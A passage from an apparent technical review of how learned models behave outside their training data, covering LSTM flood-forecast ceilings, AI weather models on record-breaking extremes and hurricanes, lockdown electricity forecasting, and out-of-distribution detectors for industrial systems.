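Some harder tests of extrapolation come from physics. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) fitted models to data from one side of a phase transition, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, and tested them on the other side. The five systems they used ranged from textbook equations to measurements on a superconductor.

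On four of the five, a neural network's average error was 23 to 40% of the standard deviation of the true values. Polynomials and two kernel methods stayed at 12% or less. One of the kernel methods was a Gaussian process that used a kernel assembled piece by piece to suit the data instead of a standard one.

The network had the lowest error on the remaining system, a layer of fluid heated from below. With weak heating the fluid stays still, and its temperature profile no longer depends on the strength of the heating. The network's units level off outside the range of their data, so it predicted a nearly constant profile, which was close to the truth. But it was worse than the other methods at locating the point where the fluid starts to move, with an error of 11% against their 2 to 5%.

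Wei and colleagues also calculate in advance how much an error could grow outside the range. If the truth and the fitted model are both quadratics, their difference is also a quadratic, and its size at x = 20 is at most about 30 times its typical (root-mean-square) size between 0 and 10. A typical error of 0.1 inside the range therefore means an error of at most about 3 at x = 20. For cubics the factor is about 170, so the guarantee is much weaker for a more flexible family of formulas.

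This calculation requires no measurements from outside the range, but it assumes that the true relationship, or at least its difference from the model, belongs to the same family of formulas as the model. That was exactly true of only one of the five systems Wei and colleagues tested, although the bound held for all five. The bound fails for the coolant curve. The quadratic's typical error between 40 and 60 litres a minute is about 0.08 °C, which would imply an error of no more than about 6 °C at 100 litres a minute, but the actual error there is 31 °C.

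### A river forecast with a ceiling

The limits of extrapolation matter in flood forecasting because the largest floods do the most damage and are the rarest in the data. Many river forecasters now use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It processes weather data day by day and carries forward a set of numbers that act as a memory of rain, snow and dry spells. Gates control how much of each day's input enters this memory and how much of the old memory remains.

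Before the memory reaches the output, the network squeezes it into hidden states h₁ to hₙ, each between −1 and 1. In the usual design, the forecast is a weighted sum of these plus a constant b, called the bias:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each hidden state in a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network stays between −1 and 1, so the forecast cannot exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|, where b is the output layer's bias and w₁ to wₙ are its weights. With weights of 30, 20 and 10 and a bias of 5, the forecast cannot exceed 65, however much it rains. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) derived this limit for trained networks in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*.

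In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden states, on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments. They measured the highest flow the networks could predict, where flow is the volume of water leaving a catchment, expressed as a depth over its whole area. This limit averaged 73 millimetres a day. The training data included 66 days above it, including a flood of 183 millimetres in August 2005, so the networks could not reproduce floods they had processed twenty times during training.

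Those days made up about 0.01% of the data. Fitting them better might have reduced accuracy on ordinary days, and measurements of extreme floods are noisy. Baste and colleagues could not determine which of several such causes mattered most.

They then tested storms larger than those in the record. On 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments, they replaced the actual rainfall with the amount that Swiss meteorologists expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest forecast was 60 millimetres a day, for a storm of 304 millimetres. Even 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days did not raise the forecast further. In the three catchments that responded most strongly, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the forecast flow was only 6% higher. Hydrologists would expect flow to rise at least in proportion to rainfall, because saturated ground absorbs less.

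Squeezing the memory was only part of the reason, because in one-day storms many hidden states were still well short of their limits. The gates had either kept the extreme rain out of the memory or discarded most of what was already there.

Larger networks and more varied data helped, but even the best network's forecasts stayed far below the largest floods in its training data. All figures in the table are in millimetres a day.

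| Network | Ceiling | Highest forecast | Largest flood in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hidden states, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 hidden states, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 hidden states, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Other remedies were less effective. Giving extra weight to the largest errors during training raised the ceiling to about 101, but the highest forecasts did not rise to match. It also made ordinary forecasts worse. A newer type of LSTM with different gates had a lower ceiling than the original. Replacing the squeezing function with one that has no upper limit made training unstable.

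For comparison, Baste and colleagues trained a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a simple model of water storage. The hybrid's forecasts had no fixed ceiling and rose by 51% between the 50-year and 300-year storms in the same three catchments. Nobody has measured how these catchments respond to such storms, so the experiment shows that the standalone LSTM's response is implausible but not how wrong it is. When both models were given the actual rainfall for the same 201 days, the standalone LSTM was slightly more accurate than the hybrid.

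### Do LSTMs fail on real floods?

The evidence from real floods is more mixed. In 2022, Frame and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network with no built-in rules about how water behaves, on data from US rivers with the largest floods removed. Baste and colleagues report that it predicted those floods better than one conventional model and only slightly worse than another.

*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to LSTMs. It compares an hourly LSTM with a hybrid model. Their overall scores were nearly the same (0.73 for the LSTM and 0.71 for the hybrid, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow). On floods rarer than one in a hundred years, the LSTM's median error in peak height was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. But the models used different rainfall data, which may account for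 some of the gap.

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of artificial tests for water models and applies them to a publicly released LSTM of a kind developed to forecast extreme floods worldwide. The LSTM turned only 35 of 526 millimetres of added extreme rain, or 7%, into runoff, although the soil could hold at most 320 millimetres. A simple model that conserves water exactly turned 56 to 100% of the added rain into runoff. Li and colleagues had to run the LSTM for an average catchment with stand-in values for some inputs, so the 7% may not apply to the full forecasting system.

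The conventional models also had faults. They passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, compared with 74% for the AI-based models, and one of them simulated 363 millimetres of water in that 320-millimetre soil.

### Equal on the test, different afterwards

Yang and colleagues' two models scored almost the same on ordinary test data but diverged on rare floods. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem "underspecification". Many different models often do equally well on the training data and the usual held-out test data, but they can behave very differently once conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues showed that even networks that differ only in their random starting values can perform equally well on ordinary test images but differently on distorted ones.

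The reactor has the same problem. Its operator matches coolant to heat load, so the tank is always near 80 °C. One model might predict 80 °C whatever the inputs, while another uses the correct heat equation. Both would score almost perfectly on readings set aside from the record. But with a load of 180 kilowatts and a flow of 40 litres a minute, the first model predicts 80 °C and the second predicts 110 °C. Testing them on more of the same record would not help to choose between them.

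*Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme industrial case at Amazon. The researchers trained three image-recognition models to locate the tines of forks that move goods between floors, so that a program could check the spacing and flag damaged forks. The models scored between 94.9 and 96.1% in the laboratory, and the researchers expected them to do about equally well in use. They then tested the models on 1,089 images from a working warehouse, where the camera had to go in a different position and each picture showed two forks.

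| Model | Laboratory score | Correct verdicts at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% |

The laboratory score measures how well a model locates parts of the fork, and the warehouse figure measures the final verdict, so the two columns can't be compared directly. Each model's rate of correct verdicts and its rate of false alarms add up to 100%. This suggests that every fork in the warehouse images was sound, in which case a program that always output "normal" would have scored 100%. The test therefore shows which models raised false alarms in a new building, but not which would catch a damaged fork there.

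Even so, one of the three models kept working in the new building, and nobody could have picked it from the laboratory scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did better because it uses a transformer, a design that other researchers have found more robust to unfamiliar images. The comparison included only one transformer, so this is at best a reasonable guess.

### Gearboxes at changing speeds and loads

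Tamang and colleagues sort the many methods for preparing a model for new conditions by the data each needs from those conditions. Transfer learning needs examples with known outcomes, domain adaptation needs only inputs, and domain generalisation needs no data from the new conditions. Domain generalisation is therefore the only one of the three options available when engineers have to build a fault detector before the machine runs under the new conditions.

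Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, tested such a method on a real gearbox. They trained a network on vibrations from a healthy gearbox and from three kinds of fault, each under two steady conditions. In the test, the gearbox moved from one condition to the other and back, and a fault appeared along the way. The network was meant to identify the fault even during the changeovers, which were not in its training data.

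The network's accuracy depended on whether the load or the speed changed. When the load moved between 20 and 15 newton-metres at constant speed, accuracy was 100%. When the speed moved between 2,000 and 1,500 revolutions a minute at constant load, accuracy on a broken tooth fell to 80%. Keeping the part of the network that processes the vibrations but replacing its final classifier with a simpler one, trained separately, raised that figure to 95%.

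The physics explains the difference fairly well. A change of load mostly makes the vibrations stronger or weaker, while a change of speed moves them to other frequencies. A gear with 20 teeth meshes 667 times a second at 2,000 revolutions a minute and 500 times a second at 1,500. A network that has learned to detect a fault near those two frequencies may miss it when the meshing frequency falls between them.

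This was a mild test of new conditions, because the network had already trained on both steady speeds and the gearbox's speed stayed between them. The 100% result for changing loads likewise covers only loads between 15 and 20 newton-metres.

### What theory can promise

Can an engineer know in advance how badly a model might do under new conditions? Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known result on this question in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to classifiers that answer yes or no, such as an alarm that predicts whether the tank will pass 85 °C in the next ten minutes. For any classifier h in the chosen family,

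error of h on new data ≤ error of h on old data + ½d + λ

Here d measures the difference between the old and new inputs that this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. The largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs of classifiers, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single classifier in the family can achieve, so it is small if one classifier could do well on both.

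Suppose the alarm is wrong 2% of the time on old data, the largest gap (d) is 10 percentage points and λ is 1%. The alarm will then be wrong at most 13% of the time under the new conditions. The engineer can estimate the error on old data from the record, and d from unlabelled readings from both periods. But λ depends on the correct answers under the new conditions, so nobody can estimate it without labelled readings from those conditions.

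λ can decide everything. Imagine a classifier that reads a valve's signal and reports whether the valve is open. The signal is high half the time, and high means open. An electrician then swaps two wires, so that high means closed. The signal is still high half the time, so d is zero, and the classifier was perfect on old data. It is now wrong every time. The bound allows for this only because λ has risen to 1, and the readings themselves look exactly as they did before.

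In the storm, warehouse and gearbox tests, most of the difficulty came from new inputs. The building doesn't affect whether a tine is bent, nor does the speed affect whether a gear tooth is broken. Extreme floods are slightly less clear, because water may start to run over the ground instead of through it. But a catchment would have responded to 300 millimetres of rain in the same way before anyone saw such a storm, so the data simply didn't cover that part of the relation. Swapping the wires changed the relation itself, and no choice of formula could have prepared the classifier for that.

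### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

French electricity demand in the spring of 2020 is a large real example of a changed relation. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied it at the power company EDF in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. Their standard model adds separate effects of the type of day, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They fitted it to half-hourly data from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested it with measured temperatures, so weather forecast errors did not affect the results.

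The model's training data included Tuesdays in late March with ordinary temperatures, but people now used less electricity on such days, and the daily pattern of demand came to resemble a Saturday's. The table gives average errors as a percentage of demand.

| Model | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
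| Adaptive, with a break at lockdown | Not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard, corrected with Italian data | Not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Standard, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |

The adaptive model adjusts the size of each effect as new demand figures arrive. It did well partly because the researchers set it to expect a sudden change on 16 March. Without that setting, its error in the first month was 3.66%. So a little under half of its improvement on the standard model came from the researchers' knowledge of the news rather than from the demand figures.

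Italy had gone into lockdown a week before France, so corrections learned from Italian data were available before there was enough French data to adapt to. Over the first two days of the French lockdown, they cut the typical error in forecasts of French electricity demand from about 3,000 to 2,000 megawatts. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by May the corrections were making the forecasts worse.

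Treating every day as a Saturday gave worse forecasts than making no adjustment, but adding those forecasts to a mixture improved it. Obst and colleagues combined about a dozen forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently done well. Including the Saturday model lowered the mixture's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its forecasts were too low while most of the others were too high.

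Giving the model an input for lockdowns beforehand would not have prevented its failure in the spring of 2020. The input would have been zero on every day from 2012 to 2019, so the fitting procedure could have given it any effect without changing the model's errors on those days. The missing input does explain the failure, and with it included, that spring would count as new conditions instead of a new relation.

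Adapting to a change can also cause errors if the change is temporary. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes forecasts for France and Germany that estimated the current level of demand and carried it forward for a year. Forecasts that started in spring 2020 carried the lockdown level forward, so they were unrealistically low for much of the following year. A version given the actual lockdown dates put demand back in its earlier range, with drops of 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 gigawatts in Germany during the lockdowns. No forecaster had those dates in advance, and nobody could tell from April's demand figures how long people would stay at home.

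## Do AI weather models fail when the weather breaks records?

Record-breaking weather is a fairly clean test of how a learned model behaves outside the range of its data, because the same physics applies in a record heatwave as on any other day. French electricity demand, by contrast, changed in 2020 because people changed how they lived. No operator adjusts the weather, so weather data are also free of the feedback that makes plant data so hard to interpret.

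AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5 data for the years since 1979. ERA5 is a reconstruction of the global atmosphere, in roughly 30-kilometre squares, that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining past observations with a physical model. A typical AI model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. ECMWF also runs physics-based forecasts, which solve equations for the motion of the air and don't depend on whether similar weather has happened before. Instruments around the world measure the weather that actually occurs, so researchers can score both kinds of forecast on thousands of broken records a year.

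### Training a model without strong hurricanes

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues controlled the training data for FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that needed little enough compute to train many times. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

Stronger tropical storms have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every training example in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the hurricane scale. For comparison, they trained models on the full data and on a version with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained five models on each dataset, with different random starting values.

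They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals in ERA5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds sped up by 140 km/h in a day. In almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms, Lee's pressure fell below 970, although about a day late. In every forecast from the models trained without them, Lee first weakened, and its pressure stayed above 980 for all five days.

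Results for the other storms were similar. If a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the reduced training data, the predicted storm weakened towards the range of strengths in that data. The output included no sign that the forecast was unreliable, so anyone using it would have prepared for a much weaker hurricane.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The models trained with and without strong storms scored about the same on global weather, on weaker tropical storms and even on the paths of the strong ones, much as laboratory scores did not distinguish between the warehouse models.

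The reduced data still contained many pressures below 988 in storms outside the tropics. These examples didn't help the model, probably because those storms work differently from hurricanes. A hurricane gets its energy from condensing water vapour, and its winds strengthen as its pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and low pressure there often comes with light winds.

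Removing strong storms from only one ocean hurt the forecasts much less. Models trained without strong storms from the western Pacific, or without those from the North Atlantic, still predicted that every test storm in that ocean would intensify. For many storms, the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. These models were worse overall than those trained on all the data, but they did about as well on three of the 13 western Pacific storms.

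This was a severe test, because a model trained on storms no stronger than Category 2 had to forecast Category 5 storms, while many weather records are broken by a small margin. It also covered only one model and one kind of weather. Even so, it shows that FourCastNet could apply what it learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but could not forecast strong storms after learning only from weak ones.

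### Dubai's rain

The same group looked for this transfer between regions in a real event, the rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, accepted by *Science Advances* in 2026). Dubai's airport recorded 144 millimetres in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth of rain (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*).

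The ERA5 reanalysis shows 60 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres across. Its maximum there between 1979 and 2021 was 33 millimetres. Yet two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, forecast about 25.

The southerly wind and the humidity were each high but within Dubai's past range. But they had never both been so high there at the same time, a new combination like the cooled reactor's heat load of 180 kilowatts and coolant flow of 40 litres a minute. In other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more, up to 126 millimetres in twelve hours.

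The researchers conclude that GraphCast and AIFS learned from those other storms, a process they call translocation. They found that both models' rain forecasts for Dubai depend on conditions far away, so the models can at least use information from distant places. Further training on modified data also supported the idea. This evidence is weaker than the hurricane experiment because the researchers did not retrain either model from scratch without the other storms, which would have cost too much.

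GraphCast did worse on storms near the top of the worldwide range. For five storms that brought roughly 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included stronger storms. The likely reasons are the rarity of such storms and the way training scores errors. If a model puts a small patch of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, training penalizes it both where it forecast the rain and where the rain fell, so it scores better by spreading the rain thinly over a wide area. This scoring probably explains why FuXi forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. Rarity alone can't explain the lower figure, because the storm was just as rare on both days.

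### Too few records, and too mild

Single storms can't show how often AI models fail, so a larger sample is needed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) identifies every case in 2020 that went beyond the highest or lowest temperature or the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for the same ERA5 grid square and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are not independent events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares.

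They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES), a single physics-based run on a fine grid. Across all weather on land, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

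The AI models predicted too few records, and when a record was broken, their forecasts were not extreme enough. The shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at values already observed. If so, they would have the same weakness as the river-forecasting networks, which could not predict floods above a fixed limit.

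### How a perfect forecast can look too low

Another explanation for that pattern is that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the outcomes that could follow from the present weather. That average can be below the record even when there is a real chance of breaking it.

Suppose a city's record is 40 °C and, given everything anyone can measure today, the temperature in three days follows a bell curve with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 1. The best single forecast, judged by squared error, is 39, but the chance of breaking the record is about 16%. Forecasters can estimate this chance with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each represent one possible outcome. In an ensemble of 50, about eight members would be above 40. If opening cooling centres costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent, the city should open them whenever the chance is above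 10%, so it should open them in this case.

In 100 days like this one, the record falls on about 16, and the temperature on those days averages 40.5. Someone who scores only the record days will find the forecast of 39 too low by 1.5 degrees on average, although no better single forecast was possible. The average shortfall is 2.4 degrees on days that beat the record by at least one degree, and 3.3 on days that beat it by at least two. This looks very much like the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, but the forecast here has no ceiling, since it would have been 42 if the possible outcomes had averaged 42.

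*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that any perfect average forecast falls short in this way on days selected for being extreme. For a given forecast, selecting days that are more extreme never reduces the shortfall.

Scoring only the record days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicted 40.5 on all 100 days would be very accurate on the 16 record days and give a false alarm on the other 84. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

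The way the days were selected can't fully explain HRES's lead. If a physics-based run were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would also average 39 on the record days. It would be just as far below the true temperature on average, and its errors would vary more. But HRES did better than the AI models on those days, so it must have had some other advantage. It might have contained more information about the coming weather, forecast extremes too readily, or benefited from the data used to score it.

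### Do the AI forecasts contain the information?

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tested how much information the forecasts contained. They used the outcomes at each place to convert each model's single-number forecasts for 2020 into sets of probabilities. For example, if the temperature had exceeded 40 °C one time in six when the forecast was 39 °C, a forecast of 39 °C would count as roughly a one-in-six chance of exceeding 40 °C. They applied the same procedure to HRES and scored the results on all days, whether or not a record was broken.

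After this correction, GraphCast outperformed HRES on every type of monthly record tested, from one to ten days ahead. Its original forecasts may have been too mild, but they still distinguished dangerous days from safe ones. Because the correction used outcomes from the same year as the test, the result shows how informative the forecasts were but doesn't show how well they would have worked as warnings in 2020.

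Biegert and colleagues also describe a parallel study of 2022 in which all the models started from the same data and the researchers scored them against it. In that study, the corrected HRES forecasts were best at short lead times but not consistently better after that. HRES may therefore have had a real advantage in the first few days, which is also when it was furthest ahead in Zhang and colleagues' test.

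### Ensembles made by AI

Newer AI models produce ensembles directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs. The comparison covers temperatures over land in 2022 and forecasts up to five days ahead. It also includes a version of the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical correction, because weather services rarely issue raw model output.

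| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Records that happened for each one forecast | Improvement in the score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | Baseline |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | About 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The percentages of missed records cover a range of lead times, and the other two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. For about two in five heat records, none of the 50 physics-based runs predicted a high enough temperature. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than in all 50 runs, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one observed.

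But these percentages again count only days on which a record was broken, so an ensemble that always included some implausibly hot members would miss none. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast too many, about 1.4 for every one that happened.

The last column avoids this problem by using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast chance and the outcome (1 if the record falls, 0 if not), averaged over all days. Lower is better. In the example above, a forecaster who says 16% every day scores 0.13, while saying 0% scores 0.16 and saying 50% scores 0.25, so the honest answer scores best. Both AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on this measure, with or without the correction.

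The 50 runs were too similar to one another, a well-known fault in forecasts of surface temperature. A simple correction fitted to the 2018 and 2019 forecasts removed most of the misses, so the results are also not evidence that physics-based models cannot produce record heat.

### Beyond the record, and in other weather

Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether the AI advantage lasts when the weather breaks a record by a wide margin. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble, again for land in 2022, but on a coarser grid and from two to ten days ahead. They measured the margin of a heat record relative to how much the hottest temperature for that month usually varies from year to year, and did the same for cold and wind. Their score covered both the chance of passing a threshold and how far the weather passed it.

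In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55 to 62% better at a threshold two units beyond it. For cold, they scored 34 to 41% better at the old record and mostly still scored better beyond it. Ten days ahead, their advantage for heat at the old record was only 2 to 10%.

Wind was harder for the AI models to forecast. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16 to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, while GenCast-mini, a small version of a DeepMind model, scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, two of the leading three, including WeatherNext 2, fell about 5% behind the physics-based ensemble at the most extreme thresholds, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

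The large gains for extreme heat are less impressive than they look. Only 28 cases in the year were two units beyond the old record, even counting each grid square separately at each time, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from days when no record fell. With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead came from those days, and its forecasts for record-breaking days were slightly worse than the physics-based ones. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but someone preparing for a heatwave would want to know that it accounts for most of the measured gain.

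### The answer depends on the reference data

For these comparisons, researchers mostly take the actual weather from either ERA5 or the analysis that ECMWF makes each day to start its own forecasts. The daily analysis uses a newer physical model and a finer grid than ERA5. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the daily analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

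Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how much this matters by retesting the single-forecast models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. They took the heat records of 2020 in ERA5 and measured the error of each two-day forecast against both datasets.

| Forecast | Typical error against ERA5 (°C) | Typical error against ECMWF's daily analysis (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
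| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

The forecasts and the selected cases are the same in both columns, but HRES goes from last place to first. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against ECMWF's daily analysis and the AI models against ERA5, so each was measured against the data it started from. They also ran a check in which HRES and versions of two AI models started from the daily analysis and were scored against it, and HRES still did best. This check used the same dataset for all the models, but it was the one that suits HRES best.

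Their finding is more robust for wind. HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used to select the records or measure the errors.

The results for AI ensembles also depend on which data they are scored against. Against ERA5, Wessel and colleagues found no consistent winner between their two AI ensembles and the physics-based one. They also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. There, WeatherNext 2's score was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's for records three days ahead and 19% better for records three and a half days ahead. Both AI ensembles also missed fewer station records, 50 to 52% compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based one. Their miss rates were still much higher than the 9 to 17% measured on the grid, and the station figures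 matter because people experience the weather at a particular place.

### What a local record leaves open

The October studies are good evidence against a general claim that AI models cannot forecast record heat, but they don't overturn the hurricane experiment. Sun and colleagues tested models on the same storms and varied only their training data, so the forecaster's dilemma can't explain why the models trained without strong storms did so much worse.

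The two results are consistent because a local record can still be within the range of a model's training data. London first reached 40 °C in 2022, but ERA5 contains many days that hot in Spain. An AI ensemble may have forecast London's heat partly by using what it had learned from other places, as GraphCast apparently did for Dubai. Nobody has shown how much of the success in forecasting records comes from this.

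Some of the record-high temperatures may already have occurred at the same place in WeatherNext 2's training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, but the version that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records through 2021, which closes this gap, and still found the AI ensembles ahead on heat when scoring the forecasts against ERA5.

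Both studies cover only 2022, so a few large heatwaves could have influenced the results. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, which varies smoothly from place to place, and they say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. This is encouraging for everyday hurricane forecasting, but the paper did not test the models on storms stronger than any in their training data.

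Testing that would require training a modern AI ensemble without a whole class of extreme weather and checking whether it still gave such weather a reasonable chance. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind. Until then, the best available evidence is that FourCastNet could learn about strong hurricanes from those in another ocean but not from weaker hurricanes. No ocean's record contains examples of a storm stronger than any seen worldwide, so a physics-based forecast remains the safer guide for such a storm.

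## Can a system tell that it is outside what it knows, and what should happen then?

Using a physics-based forecast for an unprecedented storm helps only if somebody notices that the storm is unprecedented. FourCastNet's output gave no sign of this, and most learned models' outputs don't either. Engineers therefore add a separate novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how much the current readings differ from the training data. If the difference exceeds a limit, the system can refuse to answer, switch to a simpler controller or call an operator.

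### Measuring unfamiliarity

The most direct measure is how far a new reading is from the training data. Suppose two sensors on the cooled reactor measure heat load and coolant flow, both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Because the operators match coolant to load, the two have a correlation r of 0.95. A reading of (1.5, −1.5) is ordinary on each sensor alone, but it combines a high heat load with a low coolant flow, which the operators never allow.

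The squared Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the sensors usually vary together. For two standardised readings x and y it is

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

For (1.5, −1.5) this gives 8.775/0.0975, or 90, while (1.5, 1.5) has a D² of only 2.3. If the readings follow bell curves, 99% of ordinary ones have a D² below 9.2, so the first is far outside the limit and the second is within it. With load averaging 150 kilowatts (standard deviation 20) and flow averaging 50 litres a minute (standard deviation 6.7), the flagged reading is the combination of 180 kilowatts and 40 litres a minute that ends at 110 °C.

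With a reading every minute, a 99% limit produces about 14 false alarms a day. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini (2025), in *Learning, fast and slow*, use the conventional limit of 99.73%, which would still produce about four a day at that rate. In their simulated energy system, the alarm triggers the training of an additional model.

Another method compresses each set of readings into fewer numbers, rebuilds the readings from them and measures the error. Industrial systems often use an autoencoder, a neural network trained on healthy data to do this. For our two sensors, the compressed version could be their average. Readings of (1.5, 1.5) have an average of 1.5, which reproduces both exactly. Readings of (1.5, −1.5) have an average of 0, so the rebuilt pair is (0, 0) and the squared error is 4.5, again 90 times the usual value. But readings of (10, 10) also have an error of zero, although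 nothing like them is in the record. Their D² is 103, so the distance measure would catch them.

Engineers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because models of the same type can make the same mistakes. Researchers trained five versions of FourCastNet on data without strong hurricanes, and all five wrongly forecast that Hurricane Lee would stay weak.

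Some models output a variance with each prediction. A Gaussian process gives a high variance far from its data. An ordinary neural network learns to estimate variance from its training data, so its estimate is an extrapolation outside the range of that data. A high variance may also mean that the outcome is noisy even for familiar inputs.

### What the alarms miss

If deposits lower the reactor's heat-transfer coefficient k to 0.04, the tank can reach 95 °C while load and flow are exactly average and D² is zero. No detector can find this concept drift by examining load and flow. Coolant that arrives at 30 °C has a similar effect if nobody measures its temperature.

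Monitoring the tank's temperature as well would reveal both problems, but only after the tank had started to warm. When a soft sensor estimates product quality, the laboratory may take hours to report the true value, and until then there is nothing to compare the estimate with.

Detectors that examine the model's predictions instead of the raw readings can fail in another way. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) analyses learned models that respond too weakly to control inputs. A model fitted to the experienced operator's record is an extreme case, because it estimates the effect of coolant at −0.005 degrees a step when the true effect is −2. If someone closes the valve by five steps, the tank warms by 10 degrees, but the model still predicts about 80 °C. A detector that checks whether the predicted state is familiar accepts this prediction. Closing the valve further increases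 the error but barely changes the prediction, so the detector still accepts it.

### New product or broken bearing?

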